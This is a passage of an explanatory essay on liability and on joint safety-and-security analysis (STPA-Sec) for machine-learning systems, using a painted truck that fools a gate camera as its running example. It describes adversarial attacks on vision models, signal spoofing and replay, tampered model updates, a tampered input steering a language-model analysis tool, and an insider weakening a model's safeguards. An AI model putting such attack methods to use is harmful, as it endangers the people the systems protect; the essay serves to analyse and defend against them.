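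Blame can also fall on the person nearest the failure. Selbst borrows the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver. At the warehouse, the guard who trusted the camera could be blamed in the same way.

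A court may also divide the blame. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a 2017 article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that an intervening act will probably reduce a developer's liability without removing it. Suppose the driver's injuries cost $1 million and a jury gives the painter 70% of the fault and the supplier 30%. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the supplier pays $300,000. If nobody can find the painter, the driver does not recover the other $700,000.

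Plain misuse can expose the developer to even less liability, particularly when the harm comes from a chatbot's words. Henderson and colleagues discuss a lawsuit over a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed. The court let the case proceed, but the publisher had admitted intending to help criminals. A chatbot developer is unlikely to admit such an intention, and general knowledge that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice probably isn't enough to make the developer liable for helping a crime.

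### How the EU treats a defect and an attacker together

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, puts the injured driver in a better position. Software counts as a product under the directive. The driver has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer's liability is "not reduced or disallowed" when a third party also contributed to the damage.

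According to recital 55 of the Council of the European Union's text of the directive, this includes a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the camera was defective and the driver lost €1 million, the manufacturer can therefore owe him the full amount, whatever the painter's share of the blame. The manufacturer may then try to recover money from the painter under national law. The driver no longer bears the risk that the painter will never be found.

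The driver still has to show a defect, and a successful attack doesn't automatically prove one. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" when deciding this, so a security failing can count as a safety defect. If the case is technically very complex and the driver can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

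The manufacturer can also escape liability in most cases by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states can keep or introduce exceptions. A new kind of attack might qualify for this defence, but researchers have known about adversarial examples for more than a decade. Liability can also fall if the injured person was at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update. This would rarely help against a delivery driver, who had no control over the camera's software.

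The rules cover injury to people, damage to their private property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. The warehouse can't use them to claim for lost business, nor can a developer for a stolen model. The rules also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive works alongside separate security duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, requires manufacturers to provide security updates. According to the text in Prighter's *Recital 31*, they may be liable for damage if missing updates make a product unsafe. Engineers can therefore follow a security rule for updates while an injured person makes an ordinary product liability claim.

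The directive applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", which the EU corrected in May 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover products from before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered a camera first sold on 9 December. The 1985 directive already contained a similar rule about third parties. The new one expressly extends the regime to software and explains how the rule applies to hackers.

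### When it pays to blame an attacker

A company has a reason to call a foreseeable failure an attack if that reduces what it owes. In the case of the American driver with $1 million in injuries, suppose the supplier's lawyers expect to lose 60% of the time if fog is blamed, at an expected cost of $600,000. If they can blame a painter, they expect to lose 40% of the time and pay a 30% share, at an expected cost of 0.4 × $300,000 = $120,000. Blaming the painter therefore lowers the supplier's expected cost by $480,000 without changing the model.

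Calling something an attack can also justify secrecy. A supplier that describes a fault as a vulnerability has a respectable reason to withhold the details, including those that would show how little testing it did. This is one reason an independent investigator should be able to see the restricted part of an incident report.

A supplier can more easily foresee a weakness that ordinary conditions also trigger. If mud had produced the same texture and the camera had missed muddy trucks in testing, the supplier could have discovered the problem without anticipating the painter. A court might still give the painter most of the blame, but it shouldn't accept that the failure was unforeseeable.

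AI agents make this argument more important. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that an agent may cause harm in a way that the user didn't fully choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape responsibility merely because the exact path to harm was new, complex or obscure. This seems right for the camera too, since a supplier can foresee that somebody will try to hide a truck, even without predicting the colour of the paint.

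The incentive is weaker under the EU directive, because the painter's involvement doesn't reduce the supplier's liability for a defective camera. Some incentive remains because the supplier can still argue that the attack was so unusual that the camera met any reasonable expectation of safety.

Companies can also have reasons to deny an attack. A supplier that admits to one may alarm its customers, have to notify a regulator, or invite questions about its security. If its insurance covers accidents but excludes attacks, it will prefer to call the incident a technical fault. Nobody seems to have counted how often developers misstate the cause in either direction, so the strength of the incentive is uncertain. An organisation can reduce the incentive by making sure the people who decide the cause aren't the ones who would have to pay.

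American law may also discourage companies from learning about their models' dangerous answers. Henderson and colleagues point out that liability for harmful speech often depends on what the company knew. A developer that corrects dangerous answers creates records showing that it knew the model could produce them. The same work may count in its favour as reasonable care, and courts haven't settled which effect will matter more. Lawyers may still advise a company worried about liability to write less down, which would weaken incident reporting whether or not an attacker was involved.

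### Separate duties, or one owner?

The best argument for separate duties comes from the medical devices. If the rules mention only safety, a manufacturer can submit a long and honest risk assessment that contains nothing about attackers. A separate security requirement lets an inspector see that this part is missing. The inspector can also ask for evidence suited to each duty, such as results from foggy nights for safety and a record of attempted attacks for security.

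Qi and colleagues think AI developers have shown a similar imbalance. They searched Meta's 2023 technical report on Llama 2 and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about AI security. The count is suggestive, but it is a better measure of vocabulary than of effort, because developers sometimes test a model against hostile users and call the work "safety".

The argument for a single owner rests mostly on what happens after a failure. Someone has to post the guard before anyone knows the cause, decide how much to publish, and stop one team's repair from undoing the other's. If two managers have equal authority but different duties, each can truthfully say that the other should have acted. A single owner who is responsible for the missing report has less reason to care which team's problem it was.

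Naming an owner is not enough, because the makers of medical devices were already responsible for their products and still had to be told about cybersecurity. The owner has to answer for both safety and security, and someone outside has to check each. Article 55 comes close to this, since it requires a single provider to manage risks, report incidents and protect the model, and the AI Office can ask about all three.

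Assigning responsibility to one party is harder when a supplier controls the model and a customer controls the gate. Under the EU directive, the injured driver can claim against the manufacturer and leave the companies to argue about their shares. That argument may take years, but the supplier and the warehouse need an answer on the first night. Their contract should require the supplier to test for fog and for paint as separate obligations, and it should name the person who can order a guard to the gate before either test has shown what went wrong.

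## Can one analysis cover both accidents and attacks?

One analysis can cover both accidents and attacks in most of its steps. A team can decide what the base must not lose, and which conditions must hold to prevent that loss, without knowing whether fog or a painter will cause the trouble. The team needs to treat accidents and attacks differently when it asks how each failure might happen, because only an attacker can study the defences and change his plan. Case studies of STPA-Sec, the best-known joint method, have produced useful findings, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares a joint analysis with two separate ones.

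### Starting from the loss

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, wanted analysts to look at the wider system that lets a threat do damage, rather than treat threats as the immediate cause of losses. This differs from the common practice of listing possible attackers and then trying to block each one. Defenders can change the design of a system, but they have little control over who attacks it and often know little about the attackers. It is also easier to list the few losses an organisation can't accept than all its possible attackers. Analysts still consider attackers, but only after they understand what an attack would have to disrupt.

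The approach builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use on complex systems. As *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of broken parts. A controller can be a program, a guard or a manager. It acts on its own understanding of the situation, which can be wrong even when nothing has broken. For example, a crew may make the same mistake of firing on a friendly aircraft because it lost the signal that identified the aircraft or because an enemy faked a hostile signal.

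Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, went further and proposed one inclusive definition for both words. She points out that people can define terms however they like, so they should choose definitions that help them prevent losses. A joint analysis doesn't require a single definition, though. Zhao argues that it presupposes a difference between safety and security, since there would otherwise be nothing to join.

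### STPA-Sec at the gate

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019) divides STPA-Sec into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

To define the purpose of the analysis, the team lists the losses that the base can't accept, such as deaths, damaged equipment or leaked secrets, and then the states that could lead to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a system-level hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. An attack can produce such a state, so "hazard" has a wider meaning in STPA than when it refers to fog or a worn sensor, and "dangerous state" is a clearer name. At the gate, the dangerous state is that a vehicle is approaching an open gate and the guards don't know, which doesn't specify a cause.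 The matching constraint, a condition that the system has to satisfy, doesn't specify one either: no vehicle may reach an open gate without the guards' knowledge.

The control structure is a diagram that shows who makes each decision and what information they use. The camera sends pictures to the model, and the model sends reports to the guards, who open and close the gate. The commander decides how many guards to post, and the supplier sends new versions of the model. The diagram includes people as well as software, so the team can find problems that testing the model alone would not reveal.

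An unsafe control action is a decision that leads to a dangerous state in some circumstances. The model's report can go wrong in four ways:

- The model sends no report when a vehicle approaches.
- It sends reports when the road is empty, so often that the guards stop believing them.
- It sends the report too late, when the truck is already inside.
- It stops reporting too soon, while a second truck is still following the first.

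The guards can also make an unsafe decision of their own, by leaving the gate open because they have heard nothing.

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. In STPA-Sec, unlike in ordinary STPA, the team also asks how somebody could cause it on purpose. The table shows this step for the missing report and the open gate.

| Where control fails | By accident | On purpose | A measure against both |
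|---|---|---|---|
| The view of the road | Fog or mud hides the truck | Smoke or paint hides it | A second sensor, buried in the road, detects the truck's metal |
| The camera | Its bracket slips | Somebody turns it | The software raises an alarm if a fixed post leaves the picture |
| The model | A faulty update makes it miss trucks | Somebody tampers with the update | Engineers test each update on known vehicles before installing it |
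| The link to the guardroom | The cable breaks | Somebody cuts it | The camera sends a signal every ten seconds, and silence counts as a fault |
| The guards | False reports teach them to ignore the alarm | Somebody causes false reports to achieve this | The gate stays closed until a guard has looked at the road |

The rule about keeping the gate closed helps in every row because it stops the guards from treating silence as evidence of an empty road. The buried sensor helps against both fog and paint because they work by changing the picture, which the sensor doesn't use.

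Some measures are useful only against an adversary. The ten-second signal reveals a broken cable, but an intruder could cut the cable and attach a device that keeps sending "all is well". The signal therefore needs a secret key, like the one that protected Alice's message from Eve. The intruder could still record genuine signals and replay them, so each signal should also contain a number, protected by the same key, that goes up by one every time. The guardroom can then reject old signals.

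The other measures in the table have similar gaps. A tampered update could pass every test if it fails only on one painted pattern, so the supplier should sign its updates with its own key and control who can change them. A driver who knows where the buried sensor lies could steer round it, so the base needs posts along the verge. The base should also pay people to try to get past the gate, because the team won't have thought of every way past it.

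### What two separate analyses could miss

If the base commissioned separate safety and security analyses, both teams would diagram the same system, interview the same guards and identify the missing report. Both would probably suggest retraining the model. This duplication would waste time, but whatever the analyses left out could be a more serious problem.

Each team might overlook what the guards do when they hear nothing. When a guard takes silence to mean the road is empty, no part has failed and nobody has broken in, so a safety team looking for faults and a security team looking for intrusions may both leave it off their lists.

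The teams could also create problems for each other. Suppose the safety team adds a poor-visibility warning that sends a guard outside to check. This is a sensible precaution against fog, but an intruder with a smoke machine can now draw a guard out of the guardroom whenever he likes. The security team could spot this danger only if it knew about the warning.

The teams would also need to share their work on the parts of the system outside the model. Guidance from the University of York describes a vehicle whose sensors correctly detect an obstacle. An attacker who falsifies the data sent to the ordinary software that sets the speed could still make the vehicle hit the obstacle or brake in the middle of a junction.

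Two good teams that talked every week might find all of this without a joint method. The gate example shows how a joint analysis could help, but not how often it would.

### An attacker who responds to the defence

Accidents and attacks can share one table, but attacks are harder to measure. Suppose, as in the earlier invented figures, that the camera misses 4.9% of trucks and the buried sensor misses 2%. If the two fail independently, both miss the same truck with probability 0.049 × 0.02 = 0.00098, or about once in 1,000 trucks. That estimate is reasonable for fog, which doesn't affect the sensor, but useless for a driver who has painted his truck and also knows how to avoid the sensor.

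An attacker may also change his target when the base moves a guard. Suppose the base has two gates and one spare guard, who stops any attack at his gate. Without him, an attack succeeds 70% of the time at the main gate and 35% of the time at the side gate. If he always stands at the main gate, the attacker goes to the side gate and succeeds 35% of the time.

The base can do better by choosing the guard's post at random each night. If he is at the main gate with probability q, the attacker's chance of success is 0.7(1 − q) there and 0.35q at the side gate. The two are equal when q = 2/3, which gives the attacker about a 23% chance at either gate. This works only if the attacker can't find out where the guard is that night. Fog doesn't depend on where the guard is, so against accidents the base should put him where the camera misses the most trucks.

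*The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* describes a research project that uses game theory in this way to analyze cooperative and malicious users together. It also acknowledges that objective data for estimating risk is often unavailable. At a real base, the 70% and 35% would therefore be guesses.

STPA-Sec partly avoids the difficulty because STPA is a worst-case method. A team can include a route to a loss without estimating how likely anyone is to take it, and can often block the route cheaply. But somebody eventually has to decide which measures to buy, and a list of scenarios doesn't rank the measures.

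### When the requirements conflict

A door may have to open in a fire and stay locked against an intruder. These requirements conflict when stated that loosely, but they are easier to reconcile when the team specifies who must get through, in which direction and when. People inside must be able to get out during a fire, and strangers outside must not be able to get in. A bar that opens the door only from the inside satisfies both requirements.

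The fire crew still has to get in, but if every door unlocks when the fire alarm sounds, an intruder can set off the alarm and walk in. The base might instead give the crew a key or send a guard to the door during an alarm, though someone could steal the key, and the guard might be needed elsewhere.

The camera raises the same question of whether the gate should open or close when the link fails. If it opens, an ambulance can get through, but an intruder has a reason to cut the cable. Closing it keeps the intruder out but may delay the ambulance. A guard who can open the gate by hand shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it, so the commander has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

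*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compares joint methods and lists four ways in which safety and security can interact. One may depend on the other, as when the camera is safe only if nobody has tampered with its updates. They may also reinforce each other, conflict, or have no effect on each other. The paper cites a 1999 warning from Eames and Moffett that a unified approach might hide the conflicts it was supposed to resolve. For example, if one team writes a single requirement for "appropriate door control", nobody may notice that two needs have been traded against each other.

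A joint team can guard against this by writing down the safety requirement and the security requirement separately before it looks for a compromise. Comparing every pair of requirements takes work, because n requirements make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 780 for a list of 40. According to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), Pereira and colleagues combined STPA with a US security framework to detect automatically which pairs conflict and which reinforce each other.

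### Secrecy and depth

A finished STPA-Sec analysis includes a list of ways to get past the gate. As with a detailed incident report, publishing it would help both other bases and the painter. The base could publish the losses and constraints, give the supplier the full scenarios, and restrict access to any scenario it hasn't yet blocked. But outsiders can't check whether a secret list is complete, so an independent reviewer should be allowed to see it.

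Doing both analyses well at once is a harder problem. Eames and Moffett also feared that merging them would reduce developers' understanding of the system and prevent a thorough study of either property. STPA-Sec, which grew out of a safety method, provides some support for this concern. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises it for leaving out security problems that aren't safety problems. For instance, a thief who copies the camera's pictures doesn't cause a missing report, so the analysis could leave out the theft.

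The base can list stolen pictures as a loss, but the analysis may still miss ways they could be stolen. Torkildson and colleagues listed "loss of information" among their losses and still thought the method could overlook weaknesses such as badly encrypted files. The method focuses on the decisions that control the system, and a file stored on a disk may not affect any of them.

Zhao describes another arrangement, a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security staff work fairly independently but exchange specified information at set points. This seems the better choice for any organisation large enough to employ both. At the gate, the two groups could do the first three steps of STPA-Sec together, work separately on accidental and deliberate causes, and meet again to check their measures against each other.

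### How good is the evidence?

The studies mostly compare one joint method with another. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) identifies seven joint methods in the literature. It divides them into those that assess safety and security risks one after the other and those that don't impose an order.

Torkildson and colleagues tried three methods on Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. People still operated the model remotely. FMVEA examines the system component by component, STPA with STPA-Sec starts from control actions, and CHASSIS starts from the ways people use the system. The hours in the table exclude a separate 23-hour step on mitigations.

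| Method | Hours | What it mainly found |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | 55 | Failures of single components and attacks on them |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | 82 | Problems in how components and people interact |
| CHASSIS | 82.5 | Problems in the order of operations |

Using STPA, for example, the researchers found that an operator could set a route when the dock had withheld permission because other ships were leaving. This could happen without any component failing. They concluded that the two longer methods could find more hazards than FMVEA, but that none of the three would be enough for a highly intelligent system that keeps learning.

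The comparison is informative, but it covers only one boat. The researchers tried the methods one after another, so they knew the boat better when they reached the second and third. They also warned that the methods' different inputs made it hard to compare effort directly.

*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), a follow-up on the same boat, tested whether extra security tools would help. Adding a data-flow diagram, which shows where information travels, revealed five threats that STPA-Sec had missed, most of them involving unencrypted communication. Studying possible misuses added two threats, and drawing a tree of possible attacks added one.

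They then did the security analysis before the safety analysis and identified more safety risks than in their first study. They recommend this order, but some of the new findings could instead be the result of analyzing the boat a second time or adding the data-flow diagram.

Karpati and Opdahl, who helped design CHASSIS, evaluated it at two small-to-medium suppliers of air-traffic systems. The results suggested that it was easy to use and that handling safety and security together had benefits. Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl report in an addendum on two industrial cases that one case had two participants.

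A better test would give similar teams the same system and the same number of hours. Half the teams would do a joint analysis, and the other half would each split into a safety group and a security group. Independent judges would count the serious problems each arrangement found, including conflicts between the proposed measures. Without such a test, we can reasonably say that joint methods find problems, but not that they find more than competent, separate safety and security teams would.

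### Machine-learning systems in 2025 and 2026

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) studies cameras in self-driving cars by combining the standard automotive safety and security analyses. The safety analysis rates how severe the harm from a failure could be, how often the car is in situations where that failure would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could still prevent the harm. The security analysis rates an attack's impact and feasibility. Both start from the same description of the system and cover the same five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor robustness and poor generalisation.

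One of their attacks resembles the painted truck: a sticker on a vehicle makes the model see an empty road. They rated the impact and overall risk high, but the feasibility medium because the attacker has to get near the vehicle. Adversarial training is among the remedies they suggest, but Yin and colleagues found that it made a model worse in fog. An analysis that lists weaknesses to accidents and attacks together therefore still needs to check each remedy against both.

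The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, and some of the ratings mix reasoning about accidents with reasoning about attacks. For example, they give an unfamiliar object that makes the model fail a medium feasibility because such inputs are rare. Rarity makes an accident less likely, but an attacker can choose a rare object and put it in the road.

Medical devices provide better evidence that accidents and attacks happen through the same routes. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, cite a study of adverse events in which more than 80% of the reports involved missing or wrong input data. An attacker who feeds false data to a device exploits the same dependence on input data. In their own earlier study, 11 of 15 devices were vulnerable to this kind of attack. They also found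 that, for more than 65% of American devices with machine learning, the public summaries omitted how the manufacturer had assessed security or described an inadequate method. Some manufacturers may have done security work that they didn't publish.

In *SAMD*, part of the same group (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) then automated much of the security analysis. They explain that manufacturers can usually do the early steps of STPA-Sec themselves, because they know what the device does, but need security expertise for the later ones. Their tool reads a device's documents to find the technologies it uses, such as Bluetooth. It looks up recent known weaknesses in each technology, uses a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, and writes out how an attacker could use the rest to feed the device false data.

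On five real devices, every technology the tool named was correct, but only 63.2% of the weaknesses it retrieved were. The attack scenarios scored 95.3% for accuracy, based partly on another language model's ratings. These figures measure how much of the output was correct, not how many attacks the tool missed. The tool also searches only for known weaknesses and does not cover accidents. No scenario took much more than three minutes to produce, which helps manufacturers but could help attackers just as much.

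Researchers have begun to apply STPA to more general AI systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a safety-analysis tool built on a language model. It identifies problems such as a report released with unresolved errors, which could easily be an accident, and a tampered description that steers the analysis, which is an attack. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that a deployed model's safeguards must always match its actual capabilities. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This requirement covers both a developer who underestimated the model and an insider who weakened its safeguards.

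The work required may limit how widely people use the method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and says it is used mainly where lives are at stake, as in aviation. A company with a recruitment model may not want to spend 82 hours on the analysis, let alone repeat it after every update.

### Separate standards that refer to each other

Industry has mostly kept safety and security standards separate and added guidance on coordinating them. Factories and process plants use IEC 61508 for the safety of control systems and IEC 62443 for their security. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report, gives guidance on applying the two together throughout a system's life cycle. It supplements the two standards and doesn't merge them.

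Carmakers use ISO 26262 for faults in electrical and electronic systems and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. Ward explains in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, that ISO 26262 calls for effective communication with related disciplines such as cybersecurity. An annex, which is only advisory, suggests points at which safety and security teams could exchange information, from the first concept until after production starts. ISO/SAE 21434 refers to ISO 26262 so that the two teams can align their work at the concept stage, according to a summary of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021).

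These links haven't always been enough. Fockel, Schubert and colleagues at the research institute Fraunhofer IEM and at BMW report that carmakers analyze safety and security separately, which hinders communication and adds development work. A carmaker could satisfy a general duty to communicate by holding a meeting, but it would get more from requiring both teams to use the same system diagram and to review each other's changes before anyone installs them.
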